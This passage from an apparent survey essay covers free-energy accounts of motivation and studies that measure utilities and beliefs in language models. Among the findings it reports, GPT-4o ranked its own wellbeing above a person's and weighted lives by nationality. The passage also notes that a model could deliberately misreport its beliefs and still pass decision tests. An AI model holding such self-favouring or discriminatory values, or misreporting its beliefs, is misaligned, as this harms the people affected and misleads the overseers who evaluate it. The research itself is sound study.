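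*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the formal version of this answer. In the theory, the agent minimizes the surprise of its observations under its particular model, whereas the objection assumes that it minimizes their unpredictability as such. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to being fed and 0.01 to being hungry. In a dark room with no food, an outsider could predict hunger perfectly, but each observation of it has a surprise of −log 0.01 = 4.6 under the agent's model, compared with 0.01 for being fed, so the agent should leave. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might reasonably stay.

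This answers the original puzzle, but the agent leaves the dark room because its model already predicts that it will be fed. Wentworth's conversion would let us write a model for a creature that loves dark rooms just as easily. The principle of avoiding surprise therefore doesn't predict what a creature wants until someone has specified its preferences.

Others rely on curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent that minimizes its prediction errors over the long term will explore, and so leave the room. They were replying to Sun and Firestone (2020), who had pointed out that it is hard to explain dancing, riding rollercoasters, giving to charity and reading poetry all as exploration that has a later benefit.

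Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that goals are predictions the agent holds with high precision, meaning great confidence. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth. Other predictions acquire it through habit, or when a child takes on the expectations of parents and friends. The theory could then accommodate a hunger striker, whose social or moral expectation outweighs the expectation of being fed.

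Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, call this answer elegant and summarize it as the claim that agents tend to predict good outcomes, such as a full stomach, and then act to make the predictions true. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* is sympathetic to the theory but objects to calling this optimism, because an agent that expected to sit in the dark would look for a dark room in the same way, and that would not be optimistic.

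Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, thinks the problem is serious and finds that the proposed solutions either don't fit the evidence or would require impossible amounts of computation. He allows that the free-energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealized model that isn't literally true of real creatures. In a comment on Sun and Firestone's article, Klein adds that a theory of motivation should describe how a brain with limited space, speed and energy produces its goals, as well as reproduce behaviour. He compares this to grammar, where two theories can allow exactly the same sentences while only one describes what happens in a speaker's head. This is the strongest objection because it applies even when the mathematics can represent any preference.

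### Are the preferences beliefs?

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) states that preferred outcomes are prior beliefs. This is true mathematically, since the preferences have the form of a probability distribution and enter the equations where a prior would. Whether they are also beliefs in the ordinary sense depends on how evidence affects them.

Nuijten and colleagues' T-maze agent, for example, had a preference distribution over its final location that gave the arm with the reward a probability of about 0.65 and each of the other four places about 0.09. The agent reached the rewarded arm in all 200 runs. A forecaster who had predicted this with a probability of 0.65 would raise the figure for the next run. The agent's designers had no reason to raise it, because the 0.65 reflects how strongly they wanted the agent to prefer that arm. The agent's forecasts were in a separate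 distribution, which gave each arm a 1/2 chance of holding the reward until the agent read the cue, and then changed to match the cue.

The agent therefore has two distributions over overlapping events, and only one of them changes to fit the facts, a difference philosophers call direction of fit. The information-seeking terms in the same paper are also "priors" only formally. An ordinary prior is settled before the inference begins, but these terms depend on the beliefs that the inference produces, so the computer has to adjust them as it plans.

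Defenders have a better case for living things, because some of their preferences follow experience. Van de Cruys and colleagues' account of habit implies that doing something repeatedly makes a person expect it and inclines them to do it again. A species may similarly have evolved to "expect" the temperatures at which its ancestors survived. But someone who has gone hungry for a month has excellent evidence that they will be hungry tomorrow, and wants food at least as much as before. If one distribution represented both the forecast and the wish, the month of hunger would change both.

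## Measuring utilities and beliefs in language models

The designers of the T-maze agent wrote its preferences and its forecasts into separate distributions, so anyone can look up either. A large language model has no such distributions, so researchers must infer its utilities and beliefs, if it has any, from its answers. They can't treat the fine-tuning reward as the model's utility function, because the reward scores replies, and the trained model may rank states of the world differently.

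### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "A selection of AIs are granted citizenship in Japan". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and swapped the order of the options in case the model favoured one position. Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs where the preference looked close and that they had rarely sampled. The 23 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and 18 open models from families such as Llama and Qwen.

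A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers therefore treated the utility of each state *x* as a random quantity with a normal distribution, whose mean is μ(x) and whose variance is σ²(x). If the utilities of *x* and *y* are independent, then

P(the model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5. The model should then choose *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If each variance is 2, the probability falls to Φ(0.5), or about 69%. A computer finds the means and variances that best match the observed choices.

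The standard gamble measures the size of a utility difference by the probabilities at which an agent will accept a gamble. This method measures it by how consistently the model chooses one option over another, as developers do when they fit a reward function to people's choices. It is therefore an open question whether the fitted utilities also predict choices between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's do.

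Mazeika and colleagues first checked for cycles, in which a model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, and *z* over *x*. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models, and linear functions of a large model's internal activations predicted its choices almost as well. GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or embedded them in software logs.

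For lotteries, the researchers offered options such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The difference shrank as models grew, even when the question left out the probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. This is Jeffrey's averaging rule, but a match with it is informative only if the probabilities come from somewhere other than the utilities. If there were two candidates with utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a utility of 0.5 for the event would fit even odds, and a utility of 0.7 would fit odds of five to one.

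In another test, each of 20 short scenarios had two starting states that led to two final states with different probabilities. Larger models gave the starting states utilities closer to what the final states and their probabilities would justify, much as being at the bridge was worth 0.9 to the delivery robot. The match disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, such as when hard work made a promotion less likely.

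They also asked questions without listing options, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the fitted utilities don't explain a large minority of the answers. These questions also test only what a model says it would do.

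Some of the utilities were disturbing, which matters if they guide what models do. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving *N* lives in each of several countries, and compared the curves. In GPT-4o's utilities, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Researchers still dispute how coherent language models' preferences are. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) notes that later stress tests found substantial incoherence. Andrews also cites a study that found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, though fewer when models reasoned for longer.

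### What a forced choice hides

When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often replied "A" whichever option was in that position, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. Averaging over both orders turns these replies into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predicted new choices better. This supports their interpretation, but a 50–50 split could also mean that the model has no settled view, and a forced choice doesn't distinguish the two. Someone indifferent between two holidays would choose whichever one came with a free lunch, whereas someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose.

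In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models two more possible answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". They asked about 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted. In the abstract questions, between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. Qwen 3 8B mostly answered "Depends".

Allowing neutral answers changed how closely a model's stated values seemed to match its choices. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2 when every question forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and left them out of the ranking. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation was near zero or negative for many models, because few decisive choices remained. Adding a model's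 own ranking of values to its instructions didn't reliably make its choices match the ranking, and it made the Claude models' choices match less closely.

"Depends" may be the most sensible answer to some of these questions. Truthfulness and privacy aren't full descriptions of a state, and which is better depends on the case. The neutral answers therefore don't show that models lack preferences between fully described states, only that forbidding such answers can produce a complete ranking from a model that wouldn't otherwise have given one.

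### Promising a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder to get what they want, as people usually do. They used DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. These utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and never less than 88.9%, so the models' rankings were as orderly as the earlier work would suggest.

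The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. The researchers ran the same comparison with other changes to the instructions:

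| First version | Second version | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well | Not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% |

The first result is compatible with no effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit, and promising highly ranked outcomes did no better than promising nothing. Direct urging helped in 25 of the 28, so the models could evidently have written better.

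Under expected utility theory, the experiment could have failed either because the models don't pursue these outcomes or because they don't believe the sponsor exists. Suppose extra effort would raise a model's chance of winning by 0.1, and the promised outcome has a utility 2 units above the alternative. If the model believes the promise, the effort is worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If it puts the chance that the sponsor exists at 1%, the effort is worth only 0.002. The models did worse work for harmful causes, which suggests that they didn't ignore the promise altogether. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping, so the models may have reacted to the subject without weighing any consequences.

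The loophole limits what the experiment shows about whether the models have utilities, but it doesn't help anyone predict their behaviour. We can learn almost nothing about how well these models will write from a ranking that predicts 94% of answers to one kind of question.

### Two ways of asking what something is worth

Even among questions about value, the wording can change the answer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) described a traveller or tenant to a model and asked about that person's willingness to pay. This tests whether the model's numbers come from a single utility function, though it doesn't directly measure the model's own preferences because the questions are about someone else's.

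Suppose the model estimates that the traveller would pay up to $400 for one flight and up to $500 for another, and the tickets cost $300 and $350. The first offer is then worth $100 more than it costs, and the second $150 more. If we ask the model how much the price of the second flight would have to rise to make the traveller indifferent between the offers, its answer should be $50. The researchers asked for both kinds of number about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, repeated each question fifteen times, and compared the averages for 48 pairs of offers.

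| Model | Pairs with a clear mismatch | Pairs where the preferred offer clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen had the largest average error for hotels of the six, so its low figures don't mean that it was the most consistent. Its mismatches were probably harder to establish because its answers varied more. Ford and colleagues also looked for the utility function that best fit all the answers, with no restriction on the value of any item. The remaining error was 1.6–6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 18.9–44.9% for hotels.

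Errors of a few per cent would rarely matter to a traveller, and people also answer such questions inconsistently. The researchers didn't test people on these questions, so we don't know whether the models did worse than people would. But a shopping assistant that used these numbers to choose hotels could recommend different rooms depending on which question its programmer had picked. Forced choices can't reveal this problem because they don't measure the size of a preference in two ways.

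### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

A model will also state a probability when asked. We can check the accuracy of its probabilities against how often the events happen, but a model could state accurate probabilities and base its decisions on something else. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops a way to test whether a model bases its decisions on the probabilities it states, without knowing the model's utilities.

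Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. When asked for a decision, it diagnoses heart disease in 40 of the patients. If 0.3 reflects all the model's information about whether each patient is ill, those 40 should be no more likely to have the disease than the other 60. But suppose 20 of the 40 have it, compared with 10 of the 60. The decisions then contain information about the patients' health that is missing from the stated probabilities. No weighting of missed diagnoses against false alarms could explain this, because the model gave every patient the same probability.

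A second condition is that decisions should change with beliefs, so as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards decisions that are better if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues proved that data satisfying both conditions could have come from an agent that holds the stated beliefs and approximately maximizes some expected utility. Many kinds of agents count as approximate maximizers here, including those that follow the exponential rule from language-model training.

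The test still requires that utility depend only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, not on the rest of the evidence. Without this restriction, any set of decisions would pass. A model that liked diagnosing older patients, who are ill more often, would be indistinguishable from one that believed more than it said. This problem is much like the one Aumann raised about Mr. Smith's bets. Yamin and colleagues deal with it by counting any such pattern as part of the belief.

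They tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. It gave its probabilities and its decisions in separate conversations, so that neither could influence the other.

The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. The size of the failure was measured by how much adding the model's decisions improved predictions of which patients were ill, compared with using its stated probabilities alone. The decisions reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. The second condition held more often. Nine combinations clearly satisfied it, six were compatible with a weaker version, and only Llama on fever violated it.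 For the stronger models, the stated probability seems to be an incomplete but useful summary of whatever guides their decisions.

These models' probabilities also broke the laws of probability. The chance that a patient is ill should equal the average of the chances for patients with and without some further characteristic, weighted by how common the characteristic is. The models, including ones that had done well on the decision tests, typically departed from this rule much more than a simple statistical program did. Similarly, in Zynda's example, numbers that didn't add like probabilities could still guide choices in the usual way. A sophisticated enough model could also pass the decision tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

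### Inferring costs from decisions

Once a researcher accepts the stated probabilities, the model's decisions reveal its utilities. A doctor who must either diagnose or rule out an illness should diagnose it when the probability *p* of illness is high enough that

p × (cost of a missed illness) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a model diagnoses an illness whenever its stated probability of the illness is at least 0.2. If that number is its real degree of belief, it is acting as though a missed illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. But if its real degree of belief is 0.5 when it states 0.2, it is treating the two errors as equally bad. The decisions are the same in both cases, so we can't infer the model's utilities from them without assuming something about its beliefs, or vice versa.

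In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the stated probabilities to infer the costs that best explained each model's decisions in the same four tasks. They allowed for some randomness in the decisions, so they could determine only the ratios between the costs. They also asked each model what costs it was using. The table shows how often each model's decision matched the best one under the inferred costs and under the stated costs.

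| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs inferred when given its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the decisions. But the stated costs did badly even without that comparison, and often greatly exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Asking a model how it weighs these errors is therefore not a reliable way for a developer to find out.

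For the last column, the researchers added the model's earlier stated probability to the question about what to do. This made the decisions much more consistent. It also changed the costs that best explained them, because the models became less willing to defer. The same thing happened when the researchers supplied correct probabilities. Predictions of where decisions would improve most, based on the old costs and the new probabilities, had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements. With the new costs, the correlation was 0.75. The old costs should have predicted the improvements if the new information had changed only the models' beliefs.

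In decision theory, new information about a patient changes P but not the utilities of full states. A sentence about P also changed what looked like U in these models. The inferred utilities therefore describe how a model decides under one set of instructions and may not apply under another.

Yamin and colleagues found that random errors averaging about 10% in the stated probabilities would change the main cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. This result doesn't cover systematic errors, such as a model consistently reporting a probability of 0.2 when it acts as if the probability were 0.5.

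### One belief behind many answers

A single stated probability might measure a model's belief less well than many answers taken together. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, September 2026) asked nine models to screen patients for kidney disease, identify the culprit in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and predict the results of social science experiments. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and three sizes of Gemma 3. For every case, each model gave 16 answers: one probability, two ratings of likelihood and thirteen decisions.

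The researchers assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. The probability of a "yes" to decision *j* is then given by

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z), and βⱼ is positive so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If αⱼ is 1.4 and βⱼ is 2, the model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) is −0.7, which makes *z* about 0.33. This threshold reflects the costs and benefits of the decision.

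They then estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve them. For the best models, predictions from the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the above-chance accuracy of predictions from all the other answers together.

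Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told to say yes if the probability was above one third, told that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win two points or lose one. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept the bet than to say yes to the equivalent question. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three versions. For the most capable models, a formula fitted to two versions also predicted decisions in the third, and in a subject that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

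These results are the best evidence so far that some language models act on something like a degree of belief. They too depend on an assumption connecting beliefs and utilities. If we added 1 to every logit(z) and subtracted βⱼ from every αⱼ, the model would seem more confident and harder to persuade, but the probability of every decision would stay the same. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by requiring the model's stated probability to equal z on average. Terra's thresholds match its instructions on this scale, which gives some independent support for using it.

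A model's beliefs depend partly on the reasoning it produces before it reports them, so two copies of the same model can reach different beliefs from the same evidence. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities within a case came from differences in the reasoning.

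### Fixing the utilities in advance

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tell the model the utilities, so they don't have to infer them. They give it a table of past cases, from which it can work out the correct probability for a new one, and state the loss from each error. They can then separate the loss caused by a wrong belief from the loss caused by a wrong decision.

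Suppose the correct probability is 0.4, the penalty for a false alarm is 3 and the penalty for a missed case is 7. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for saying yes and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for saying no, so the model should say yes. If it states a probability of 0.2, that belief implies saying no, so the belief has a loss of 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. If the model then says no, its decision follows from its stated belief and adds no loss. If it says yes, the decision makes up for the error and has a loss of −1. A negative loss suggests that the model acted on a better belief than the one it stated.

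On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors in belief or decision when they reasoned before answering. On harder problems, most of their losses came from wrong beliefs. When GPT-5.5 couldn't reason first, it made many more poor decisions, choosing the better option only 87–90% of the time even when the researchers gave it the probability. A model's coherence therefore depends partly on how much it reasons before answering.

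The measured losses from wrong beliefs depend on what counts as the correct probability. In the main test, the correct probability was based on how many of a case's features were present. When the researchers recalculated it based on which features were present, the measured losses fell. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable conclusions from a different assumption about the data.

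Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on beliefs and decisions separately. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved its probabilities but didn't always improve its decisions as much. Rewarding good decisions improved its decisions but left its stated probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. An ideal agent would need better beliefs to make better decisions of this kind. This model seems to have learned a shortcut from the evidence to the decision, which an observer could easily mistake for a belief.

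### Utilities, beliefs, both or neither?

Smolin and Wilder describe, without endorsing, a philosophical view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its actions well enough. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Terra has beliefs about whether a patient has kidney disease and whether a player is the werewolf, while the smaller models' beliefs are much less definite. Each test involved a single decision about a question with two possible answers, so the tests don't show that a model keeps a consistent set of beliefs through a long task.

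The case for utilities is weaker. Models have orderly rankings of states, in the sense that a utility function predicts their forced choices. They also act as if some errors were worse than others, and the best models can follow error penalties that a user specifies. But the rankings didn't affect how well models worked, and the inferred penalties changed with the wording of the task. The evidence is compatible with many local preferences, each tied to a kind of question, but it doesn't support attributing to these models one stable utility function over states of the world that guides everything they do.

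The difference between beliefs and utilities may come partly from what researchers measured. To study beliefs, they asked about decisions where the belief plainly mattered, while to study utilities, they asked about the fate of nations and then looked for effects on translations and essays. No study described here ran both kinds of test on the same models, and developers have since released more capable ones. A fairer test of utilities would give a model real control over an outcome it ranks highly and good reason to believe that its actions would produce it.

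Andrews suggests testing beliefs and utilities together, without asking the model to state either. The model would divide a budget between tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it doesn't, at prices that change from round to round. Suppose it buys more rain tickets and fewer dry-weather tickets than in the round before. If it maximizes expected utility and values each extra dollar less than the last, rain tickets can't have become relatively more expensive. A 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito extends this reasoning to any number of rounds and states. It gives a condition that the purchases satisfy if and only if some probability distribution and some utility function of this kind would explain them.

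As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no such test on a language model. If a model passed, its choices would fit at least one pair of P and U. But Mr. Smith would also pass, even though the probability inferred from his choices, 2/3, isn't the one he holds. Researchers would still have to compare the inferred probabilities with those the model states and with how often it rains.
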